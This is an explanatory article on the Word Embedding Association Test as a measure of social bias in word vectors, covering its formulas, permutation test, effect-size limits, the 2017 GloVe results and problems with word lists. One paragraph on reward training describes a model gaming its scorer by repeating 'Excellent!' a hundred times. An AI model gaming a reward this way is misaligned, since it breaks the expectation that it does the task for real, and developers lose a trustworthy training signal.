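# Word-embedding association tests (WEAT) as measures of social bias and as training signals for debiasing

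## Word vectors, the Implicit Association Test and the meaning of bias

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for social associations in word embeddings, the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language software uses to represent words. It compares how close two sets of target words, such as European-American and African-American first names, are to two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, devised it as a counterpart for text to the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. Researchers have since adapted the test to newer models, and some have trained models to score lower on it. The meaning of a score depends on how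 the vectors arise, on the experiment the test imitates, and at least as much on what the user means by "bias", a word the field has used loosely.

### How words become vectors

Linguists of the 1950s, among them Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. This is the distributional hypothesis, and all word embeddings rest on it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word, but who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and who has read much the same about spinach and chard, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

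A program can get to the same place by counting. It goes through a large body of text and records, for each word, how often every other word occurs within, say, four words on either side. These are a few of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin print for Wikipedia:

| | near "pie" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, and with only two columns one can draw it as an arrow on paper. The arrow for "cherry" runs almost exactly along the "pie" axis. The arrows for "digital" and "information" run almost exactly along the "computer" axis, though the one for "information" is about twice as long. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows and ignores their length:

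cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) / (√(v₁² + v₂²) × √(w₁² + w₂²))

For "cherry" and "information" the numerator is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860. The vectors' lengths are about 442 and 3,325, and their product is roughly 1.47 million, so the cosine is about 0.006. For "digital" and "information" the cosine is 1.000 to three decimal places. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Frequent words have longer count vectors, so without dividing by the lengths they would look similar to nearly everything. Each additional column adds a term to the sums. With the counts for "data" included, the two cosines become 0.018 and 0.996.

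A full table of this kind has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most of its cells hold zeros. Embeddings compress the same information into between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word. The word2vec software does this by prediction. It gives every word a random vector and then works through the text. When it reaches the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", it shifts the vector for "apricot" slightly towards the one that represents "jam" as a neighbour and away from those of randomly drawn words such as "Tolstoy". GloVe, the method whose vectors Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested, instead fits its vectors to ratios of co-occurrence probabilities over the whole corpus. With both methods, the individual numbers can be negative and no longer have a simple meaning such as "times seen near pie".

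Two words can have similar vectors without appearing next to each other in the text. "Said" and "remarked" do because they occur in similar contexts. A first name may likewise lie near pleasant words because people write about its bearers in the kinds of sentences where pleasant words also occur, not because anyone called them pleasant. The size of the context window also affects which words lie close together. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which a window of two words on each side put "Hogwarts" close to the names of other fictional schools, while a window of five put it close to "Dumbledore". Because word2vec starts from random values, two runs on identical text can yield different vectors. For studies of word associations, Jurafsky and Martin recommend training several sets of vectors on resampled documents and averaging the results.

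Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rodents or computers. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 produce contextual embeddings, in which the vector for "mouse" changes with the sentence around it. WEAT, as originally defined, needs one vector per word, so it applies to static embeddings. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) notes that static embeddings are not used in work with large language models, but it includes WEAT because it is relevant to the measures that later researchers built for sentence vectors.

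### What happens in an Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the IAT in 1998. A participant sits at a keyboard and sorts words or pictures as fast as possible with two keys. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard session of seven blocks, here in a version about the American presidential election of 2000:

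| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | pleasant or Bush | unpleasant or Gore |
| 4 | 40 | pleasant or Bush | unpleasant or Gore |
| 5 | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6 | 20 | pleasant or Gore | unpleasant or Bush |
| 7 | 40 | pleasant or Gore | unpleasant or Bush |

Half of the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order, because people tend to sort faster in whichever pairing comes first. If someone sorts faster when Bush shares a key with the pleasant words than when Gore does, psychologists infer that this person associates Bush more strongly with pleasantness. Researchers still disagree about how reliable one person's result is.

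To score the test by the rule that Greenwald and colleagues recommended in 2003, the analyst discards any trial longer than ten seconds and replaces the time of each wrong answer with the block's average for correct answers plus 600 milliseconds. The analyst then averages the times within each of the four combined blocks, subtracts block 3's average from block 6's and block 4's from block 7's, and divides each difference by the standard deviation of that person's times in those two blocks. The person's score is the mean of the two quotients. If someone averages 750 milliseconds in block 4 and 900 in block 7, with a standard deviation of 300, the quotient for that pair is (900 − 750) / 300 = 0.5.

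The effect size for a whole sample is the mean of the participants' scores divided by the standard deviation of those scores across participants. For 7,734 people who took a race IAT on a Yale website, it was about 1.0 under the new scoring rule and 0.82 under the original one. Both figures come from the same participants' key presses, so the difference is due entirely to the scoring.

WEAT has no participants, so its effect size divides by the spread between words, whereas the IAT's divides by the spread between people. The difference is easy to miss because both effect sizes are called d and are often similar in size. In the original IAT experiment on flowers and insects, 32 people produced an effect of 1.35 in favour of flowers. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested the same words in GloVe and got 1.50, on a scale that cannot exceed 2. The 1.35 reflects how consistently people differed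 from zero, while the 1.50 reflects how cleanly 25 flower names separate from 25 insect names in a single set of vectors. The higher figure therefore does not show that the web is more biased against insects than those 32 people were, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues themselves ruled out any direct numerical comparison. They describe WEAT as roughly like observing the average association of everybody who wrote the corpus, without being able to see how those writers vary. The writers are also not a defined population, since nobody sampled them.

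### Regularity, stereotype and harm

In machine learning, "bias" can mean prior information, the expectations that a system brings to a new case. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues start from this sense, in which associating flowers with pleasantness is a harmless bias. Some biases of this kind are accurate. Jurafsky and Martin describe a study of twentieth-century texts in which the closeness of occupation words to women's names tracked the share of women who held those jobs.

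Gallegos and colleagues define stereotyping as applying negative and generally immutable abstractions to a labelled social group. The same vectors may encode both an accurate statistic and a stereotype, and arithmetic on cosines will not separate the two. In one well-known case, researchers took the word2vec vector for "computer programmer", subtracted "man", added "woman", and found that the nearest occupation was "homemaker". That result partly reflects who worked as a programmer when journalists wrote the training text, but it is also demeaning for software to return it.

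Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reserve the word "prejudice" for harmful bias and hold that one can identify it only by its negative consequences. By that definition, WEAT alone cannot identify prejudice, because it compares word vectors and does not measure consequences. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had measured a consequence in hiring. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, varying only the names, and found that candidates with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to the names from that experiment and found the European-American ones closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, or 1.28 with a shorter list of attribute words. They linked this result to the employers' decisions, which had not involved word vectors, by assuming that closeness to pleasant words stands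 in for an invitation to interview. The assumption may be reasonable, but the test did not establish it.

Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. The website where Greenwald and colleagues gathered their data told visitors that many people who show an automatic preference for White people over Black people are not prejudiced in the ordinary sense, which involves endorsing negative attitudes or discriminatory behaviour.

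Researchers distinguish representational harm, in which a system portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists, from allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or services unfairly. A model that links "Muslim" with "terrorist" does representational harm even if nobody loses a job over it. A résumé screener that marks down women's names does allocational harm, whether or not applicants see its output. Gallegos and colleagues add that representational harm can contribute to allocational harm. Jurafsky and Martin classify the association between African-American names and unpleasant words as representational harm. They discuss allocational harm only for cases where someone uses such vectors in a task such as searching for programmers to hire.

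Much of the research has blurred these distinctions. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read all 146 papers they could find on bias in language-processing systems, 54 of which dealt with embeddings. Twenty-three papers gave only a vague motivation or none. Thirty cited allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to warn of discrimination in hiring and then measure stereotypes rather than any effect on hiring. Blodgett and colleagues also found the label "racial bias" applied to quite different things, including the WEAT result for names, which concerns how text portrays people, and the tendency of toxicity detectors to rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive, which concerns how a system treats the people who write.

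A defender of association tests could argue that a demeaning portrayal is bad in itself, even without hiring statistics to show its effects. Blodgett and colleagues would agree, since they recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right. They also credit WEAT with a grounding in social psychology that most of the techniques they surveyed lack. But they object that the argument for why a result is harmful is missing. They ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and an effect size does not provide this information. Their survey stops in May 2020, but in 2024 Gallegos and colleagues made much the same complaint about research on large language models.

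### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Researchers compute intrinsic measures of bias from a model's internal vectors, and WEAT is the standard example. Extrinsic measures come from what a system does on a task, such as how often a toxicity detector wrongly flags harmless tweets by speakers of different dialects. Gallegos and colleagues point out that some researchers instead call bias intrinsic when it is already present in a general-purpose model and extrinsic when it arises from adapting that model to a particular task, however they measure it.

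Intrinsic measures are easy to run. WEAT requires only a file of vectors and four lists of words, whereas an extrinsic measure requires a working system and usually a labelled set of test cases. Jurafsky and Martin nonetheless rank performance on real tasks as the most important evaluation of vectors in general. An association in the vectors may have no effect on a system's output, or the system may amplify it, and only testing the system can show which happens.

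### Training a generator on a reward

Developers can also use a score to train a model that writes text. A program scores each of the model's responses, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a high score, or reward, more likely. The scorer is often a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, as Jurafsky and Martin describe, but any computable number can be the reward, including a bias score. Training can raise the reward in ways the developers did not intend. Lecture slides from Berkeley CS 288 (2026), a course on language processing, give the example of a model that repeats "Excellent!" a hundred times because the scorer gives the word a high score. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises r − β × KL. Here r is the reward, β sets the strength of the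 penalty, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of their log-probability under the trained model minus their log-probability under the original. A response with a probability of 0.02 under the trained model and 0.001 under the original contributes ln 20, or about 3, to that average; with β at 0.05, the penalty for this response is 0.15. The penalty for a hundred repetitions of "Excellent!" would be far larger, because the original model would almost never have written them. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use omit the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He links the change to rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a sum, which are much harder to exploit than a learned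 model's scores. A bias score is not a reward of this kind, because a program has no correct answer to check it against.

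## Computing a WEAT score and reading it

Let X and Y be the sets of target words, and A and B the sets of attribute words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, gives the formulas below. *Science* published the paper, a revised account of the 2016 study, in April 2017.

### From cosines to an effect size

Each target word w first gets an association score, its mean cosine similarity to the words in A minus its mean cosine similarity to the words in B:

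s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose a name has cosines of 0.30 and 0.26 with two pleasant words, and 0.20 and 0.16 with two unpleasant ones. The means are 0.28 and 0.18, so the name's score is the difference, 0.10. A positive score means that the word is closer to A than to B, and a negative score means the opposite.

Now let X contain this name and another that scores 0.06, and let the two names in Y score −0.02 and −0.06. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y:

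s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

Here it is 0.16 − (−0.08) = 0.24. The effect size uses means instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words, X and Y together:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y

The two means are 0.08 and −0.04, a gap of 0.12. The mean of all four scores is 0.02, and the scores differ from it by 0.08, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.08. The squared differences sum to 0.016. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.063, and dividing the gap by that standard deviation gives a d of 1.90. Statisticians who treat the words as a sample divide the sum by three instead, which gives a standard deviation of 0.073 and a d of 1.64.

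The published formula does not specify whether to use the sample or the population standard deviation. May, Wang and colleagues, who adapted WEAT to whole sentences in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), checked the replication files and found the sample version. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) also uses it. The choice changes d by about 1% with 25 words in each target set but by 15% with two, so anyone who reports a d from short lists should name the version.

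### The permutation test

The p-value rests on a thought experiment. If it made no difference which target words belonged to X and which to Y, then the real division of the words would be no more lopsided than a random one. The test therefore pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often the statistic comes out at least as large as the real one. Four words allow six divisions:

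| Scores in the first set | Scores in the second set | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 | −0.02, −0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.10, −0.02 | 0.06, −0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.10, −0.06 | 0.06, −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.02 | 0.10, −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.06 | 0.10, −0.02 | −0.08 |
| −0.02, −0.06 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.24 |

The real division, in the top row, has the largest statistic of the six, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. This is the lowest possible p with four words, so no result can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Three words in each set allow 20 divisions and a lowest possible p of exactly 0.05. Four in each allow 70 divisions, and eight in each allow 12,870.

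Caliskan and colleagues' published definition counts only divisions with a strictly larger statistic than the real one. In this example there are none, so p would be zero, which makes no sense for a test with six possible outcomes. May and colleagues therefore count ties too. The 2017 calculations avoided the problem because they did not enumerate divisions. Two sets of 25 words can be divided in about 126 trillion ways, so Caliskan and colleagues sampled 100,000, fitted a normal curve to the resulting statistics and calculated p from the curve's tail, which is how 100,000 samples can produce a p-value of 10⁻⁸. May and colleagues, whose data did not always follow a normal curve, enumerate every division when there are at most 100,000 and sample otherwise. Their sampled p-values cannot fall below 0.00001.

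With lists of a given length, p and d carry nearly the same information. Over all equal divisions of the target words, d (computed with the sample standard deviation) averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of words in each set. That is 0.5 for n = 8 and 0.28 for n = 25. One of the 2017 tests, with eight words in each set, gave a d of 1.06, which is 2.12 standard deviations above zero. A normal curve has 1.7% of its area above that point, close to the published p of 0.018.

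The same arithmetic can explain why a test with a larger d sometimes has a weaker p-value. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods*, a 2026 paper from the BIAS project, applies WEAT to Icelandic vectors from fastText, another static embedding. A test of gender and fields of study gave a d of 1.01 with a p of 0.062, which the paper's table marks as no bias detected. A test of gender and career gave a d of 0.96 with a p of 0.019, which counts as detected. The lists presumably differed in length. The two associations are about equally strong and only the amount of evidence differs, so the results don't show that Icelandic text associates gender with careers but not with fields of study.

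The test is one-sided, so the order of the lists matters. Swapping X and Y in the worked example changes d to −1.90 and p to 1. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which extends WEAT to other languages, explains that a negative d means the association runs the other way, and a p above 0.95 means the result would be significant if the target sets were swapped. One of the Icelandic tests, on sexual orientation and success, had a d of −1.36 and a p of 0.83, which is not significant in either direction. The paper also adjusts the test statistic for target lists of unequal length, where a plain difference of sums would depend partly on which list is longer.

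*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) treats p as a relative measure rather than a test of significance, with a value nearer 0.5 suggesting a weaker stereotype. This is defensible, but when the word lists are fixed, p mostly repeats the information in d.

A non-significant WEAT result is weak evidence for any conclusion. May and colleagues stress that WEAT can confirm an association but cannot establish that none exists, as do Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*.

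### Why d stops at 2, and what it leaves out

A large d does not necessarily mean a large difference between the groups. If we divide every score in the worked example by 100, the names in X score 0.0010 and 0.0006, those in Y score −0.0002 and −0.0006, and the difference between the group means shrinks from 0.12 to 0.0012. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so d is still 1.90, and p is still 1/6.

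Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that with a single word in each target set, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the similarities. When they compared "dog" with "cat" on the attributes "womanly" and "manly", the test statistic was only 0.001, but d was 2.0. They also describe such results as highly significant, with p-values of zero, but this part of their criticism is weaker. Two words can be divided between the target sets in only two ways, and p is zero because the test counts only divisions whose statistic is strictly larger than the observed one. Counting ties would make p 0.5, which is not significant.

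The ceiling of 2 follows from how the variance splits up. When X and Y have the same number of words, the mean of each lies exactly half the gap away from the overall mean. The variance of all the scores is then

variance = (gap / 2)² + W

where W is the average squared distance of the words from the mean of their own set. In the worked example (0.12 / 2)² is 0.0036 and W is 0.0004, which add up to the 0.004 found earlier. Since W cannot be negative, the standard deviation is never less than half the gap, and the gap divided by it is never more than 2. It equals 2 only if all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another. Schröder and colleagues prove the same bound by a different route. With the sample standard deviation the ceiling is a little lower, at 1.73 for two words in each set and 1.94 for eight.

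So d measures how cleanly two sets of words separate relative to the spread within them, not how far apart they are. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) repeats the usual advice to read d like Cohen's d, the standard effect size in psychology, for which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But Cohen's d normally divides by the spread within the groups and has no ceiling. For the worked example, that calculation gives 0.12 / 0.02 = 6. The two measures nearly coincide for small effects but differ more for large ones, so a WEAT d of 1.5 corresponds to a conventional d of about 2.3. Calling 0.5 "medium" is also unsafe when the lists have eight words, since random divisions of the same words typically produce values of that size.

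WEAT divides by the standard deviation because raw gaps are hard to compare between embeddings. Schröder and colleagues show that the highest association score any word can reach equals the distance between the averages of the two attribute sets (with every attribute vector scaled to length 1), and this distance differs from model to model. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained vectors of different dimensions on the same sample of Wikipedia and found that the cosines between random pairs of words shrank as dimensions were added. A related measure of gender bias, which uses cosines without standardising them, shrank too, so a developer could have lowered the measured bias just by adding dimensions. Standardising cancels any uniform shrinkage in d, but it also means that a gap of 0.0012 can produce the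 same d as a gap of 0.12. Anyone publishing a d can address this by also reporting the gap and the individual scores.

The individual scores also show things that d cannot. Adding 0.30 to all four scores in the worked example makes every name much closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but d remains 1.90. A positive d for European-American names thus means that they are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. It does not show whether the African-American names are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. Associations can also cancel out. If X and Y each contain one word that scores 0.10 and one that scores −0.10, d is zero even though all four words are associated with an attribute. If all the target words have the same score, d is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

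Ranking results by d can also mislead. Schröder and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small contextual model, to compute association scores for stereotypically male and female job titles. A shorter list of titles separated the two groups more clearly than a longer one but had a lower d, because the scores within each group were more spread out. A method can therefore lower d by increasing the spread within groups without bringing them closer together. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT is suitable for confirming a bias but not for quantifying one, though they say very large differences in d are probably informative.

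Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to averaging cosines before computing d. They simulated two sets of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words, drawing every cosine at random around zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, so that there was no underlying bias. One of their samples nevertheless had a d of 1.27. Using that sample's individual cosines, they found that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the target groups ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute set and included zero for the other. A plot showed two heavily overlapping clouds with a few outliers.

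The discrepancy arises because each association score averages sixteen cosines, which cuts the standard deviation from 0.08 to about 0.04, and d divides by the smaller number. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak chose this sample because it was unusual. With eight words in each set, chance should produce a d that far from zero only about once in a hundred tries, so the example is not evidence that the permutation test raises false alarms too often. It does show that d can exceed 1 even when individual word pairs hardly differ. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend modelling the raw cosines and including neutral words as a control group, which the original test lacks.

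### The ten tests of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that GloVe's developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, the largest of the four corpora available. The file has a 300-dimensional vector for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens. Using ready-made vectors meant that the researchers could not tune them to get a result, and that they were testing something other developers built into products.

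"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" takes its word lists from published IATs that concerned attitudes in society at large and used words instead of pictures. It leaves out African-American names from the original experiment that were too rare in the corpus, along with an equal number of European-American names chosen at random. It also repeats all the tests with word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. In the table, a dash marks the two tests that use names from the résumé experiment, for which no IAT exists.

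| Test | Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set | d in the human IAT (participants) | d in GloVe | d in word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| 2 | musical instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 3 | European-American, African-American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 | 0.58 |
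| 4 | the same groups, names from the résumé experiment | pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| 5 | as in test 4 | a shorter pleasant, unpleasant list | 16 | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 6 | male, female names | career, family | 8 | 0.72 (39,000) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 | mathematics, arts | male, female terms | 8 | 0.82 (28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| 8 | science, arts | male, female terms | 8 | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
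| 9 | mental, physical disease | temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.01 (135) | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 10 | young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 (43,000) | 1.21 | −0.08 |

(The counts are for GloVe; tests 4 and 5 had 18 names in each set with word2vec.)

In GloVe, all ten associations have p-values below 0.05. They run in the same direction as the human associations or, for tests 4 and 5, in the direction expected from the résumé experiment. Caliskan and colleagues expected the smaller news corpus to be noisier, particularly for names, and the last column matches this expectation. The effect size for the original test of European-American and African-American names falls from 1.41 to 0.58, and the effect size for young and old people's names falls to about zero. The 2016 draft reported significant effects in every test with word2vec. The published version corrects this, which is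 one reason to cite it instead.

The GloVe results agree with the human results only in direction. The test of careers and families has the lowest d of the eight human experiments and the highest of the GloVe results. Across those eight tests, the correlation between the human and GloVe values of d is about −0.14, which with so few points amounts to no relation. No claim in the paper requires the two to be correlated, and Caliskan and colleagues repeat their warning against comparing them, since the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people.

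The warning applies to p as well as d. In an IAT, a p of 10⁻⁸ means that the preference would be very surprising if people in general had none, so it supports a conclusion about people who weren't tested. The p of 10⁻⁸ for names in GloVe means that a random division of those 64 names would almost never separate them so well along the line from pleasant to unpleasant. The test holds the vectors and attribute words fixed, so p does not account for how the result might change with a different corpus, another training run or other attribute words. (Caliskan and colleagues describe the procedure in words as a permutation of the attribute words, but their formula divides up the target words.) The fall in d from 1.41 to 0.58 between two sets of vectors is a change of this kind.

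### One word at a time

For questions about single words, Caliskan and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which later researchers call the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT. It starts from the same difference of mean cosines as the association score but divides by the spread of that one word's cosines over all the attribute words:

WEFAT score of w = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B

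When the attribute lists are of equal length, this score also has a maximum of 2, for the same reason. The user then takes a fact about what each word names, such as the percentage of women in an occupation, and uses linear regression to test whether the scores are correlated with these facts.

Caliskan and colleagues took occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2015 figures. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so they shortened titles to single words where they could ("chemical engineer" became "engineer") and dropped the rest. For each of the 50 remaining occupations, they computed a WEFAT score using eight female and eight male terms, such as "she", "daughter", "he" and "son". The correlation between the scores and women's share of the workers in each occupation was 0.90.

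They did the same with 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly, Jamie and Robin, and compared the scores with 1990 US census data. To filter out names that share a vector with an ordinary word, such as "Will", they discarded the fifth of the names whose vectors lay farthest from the average of all the names. The correlation was 0.84, and they suggest that the age of the census data may have weakened it.

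Correlations this high are remarkable for vectors computed from text alone, but they do not show that the vectors represent the proportions accurately. A correlation stays the same if every score doubles or if every occupation shifts towards "female" by the same amount, so it could reach 0.90 whether the differences between nurses and engineers in the corpus were accurate or exaggerated. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak cite research in which the corpus linked women with typically female occupations far more strongly than employment figures warrant.

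### Prejudice or fact

A gender score that tracks labour statistics this closely may not measure prejudice at all. Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "simply veridical" in their abstract, because the associations reflect how men and women are distributed over careers and names. They tie prejudice to consequences in both the draft and the published paper, but the published paper uses new terms. There, a bias is "stereotyped" if it derives from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and only actions based on such a bias are "prejudiced".

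In the 2016 draft, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan argued that software that rates job applicants should not use the association between occupations and gender, but software that reads old job advertisements to estimate whether men or women did the work needs it. They wrote that "eliminating bias is eliminating information" and that "eliminating prejudice takes more thought". The vectors, and hence the WEAT score, could be identical in both cases.

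Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to pick one. In the paper's own check of Google Translate, the 2016 version of the service chose "he" for most of the 50 occupations and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of the word vectors predicted the choice almost perfectly. The association may have been accurate as a statistic about nurses, but the pronoun in the translation was still a guess about a particular nurse, whose gender the Turkish sentence does not mention.

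The answer is persuasive for occupations, but it does not apply to all ten tests. Occupation scores can be checked against employment figures, such as the percentage of women among engineers. No comparable statistic exists for the pleasantness of people called Jamal or Brad, so a defender of the vectors can claim only that tests 3 to 5 reflect how people write about the world, not how it is. Even for occupations, an association can be both factual and unjust, since the employment figures may partly result from discrimination. The draft acknowledges that the associations reflect present and past inequalities.

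Test 9 is harder to classify. It comes from a psychological study of the stigma attached to depression, and it shows mental illness closer to words such as "fleeting" and "unstable", and physical illness closer to words such as "chronic" and "constant". The draft leaves open whether the stigma found in such studies is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, a news article about the 2017 paper, Narayanan proposes that developers treat biases as part of the language and state explicitly which are acceptable in a given system, instead of trying to remove them all.

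## Choosing the word lists and allowing for word frequency

WEAT produces a score for any four lists of words, whether or not they represent the concepts the user wants to measure. A few dozen first names have to represent a whole population, and words such as "love" and "peace" have to represent pleasantness in general. Two reasonable lists for the same concept can produce different scores. A score can also be misleading if some words in a list are much rarer than others in the text used to train the embedding.

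### Where the words come from

Researchers often call the words on such lists "seeds". In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from the text under study, and six borrowed from psychology or another social science. Others relied on census data, dictionaries, crowd workers or the researchers' own judgement, and some combined several of these. Borrowing makes results easier to compare, but Antoniak and Mimno found that researchers often reuse lists because earlier papers did, without checking that the words suit the new text. In one case, Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

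Some lists include words that already favour a particular result. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so any comparison of women and men on domestic work is tilted towards women from the start. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds stereotypes about weight and age into the measure. A list of unpleasant words includes "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which describe circumstances as much as they express sentiment. If newspapers report sympathetically on poverty in a community, its members' names may still move closer to "unpleasant". A high d could therefore reflect either the writers' dislike of these people or their descriptions of hardship.

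The word lists for social groups also have problems. Names are a rough proxy for race, and lists of male and female words leave out people who are neither. Among the lists Antoniak and Mimno collected, one of Black surnames begins with Harris, Robinson and Howard, and the matching list of white surnames begins with Harris, Nelson and Robinson. To measure how well paired lists separate, they ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction from one list to the other and scored the difference between the two lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair of career and family lists scored 0.93, but the surname lists scored 0.05, so a WEAT that used those surnames would probably detect little bias even in embeddings trained on very prejudiced text.

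Even lists with the same label can give different results. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word2vec on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words lay to the average of a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying ones for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. One list starts with "woman", "girl" and "she", another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". The second presumably reflects attitudes to certain jobs as well as to women, which a reader could not tell from the label "female words".

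### The opposite pole and the kind of text

WEAT always measures one list against another, so the result depends as much on the comparison list as on the list for the group itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that a user could exploit this. "Door" came out more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female than "curtain" when they were "man" and "woman". Each list contained only one word, which made the result easy to steer. Averaging over longer lists should make steering harder, but the six lists of female words show that it does not remove the problem.

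The same words can also mean different things in different texts. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, ran five gender tests on vectors from news, Twitter, biomedical papers and GAP, a small Wikipedia-based corpus with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. They used the same lists throughout. A positive d means that the words named first are closer to male terms:

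| Test | Google News | Twitter | Biomedical papers | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| career, family | 1.37 | 1.31 | −0.42 | 1.44 |
| mathematics, arts | 1.02 | 0.65 | −1.40 | 1.04 |
| science, arts | 1.25 | 0.74 | −0.98 | 0.71 |
| intelligence, appearance | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| strength, weakness | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

(The biomedical figures are for vectors trained with a window of two words. With a window of 30, the score for career and family rises to 0.67.)

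Chaloner and Maldonado conclude that the biomedical text shows the least gender bias, but the large negative scores may instead mean that the word lists do not work there. The arts list includes "novel", which in a biomedical paper usually means "new", and the mathematics list includes "addition", which probably occurs mostly in the phrase "in addition". Chaloner and Maldonado acknowledge that biomedical text may contain a form of gender bias that these tests miss.

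The GAP results are based on too few words. GAP's vocabulary has only 7,400 words and lacks 21 of the 25 intelligence words and 18 of the 25 appearance words, so the d of −0.64 compares four words with seven. The d of 1.04 for mathematics and arts is based on two mathematics words.

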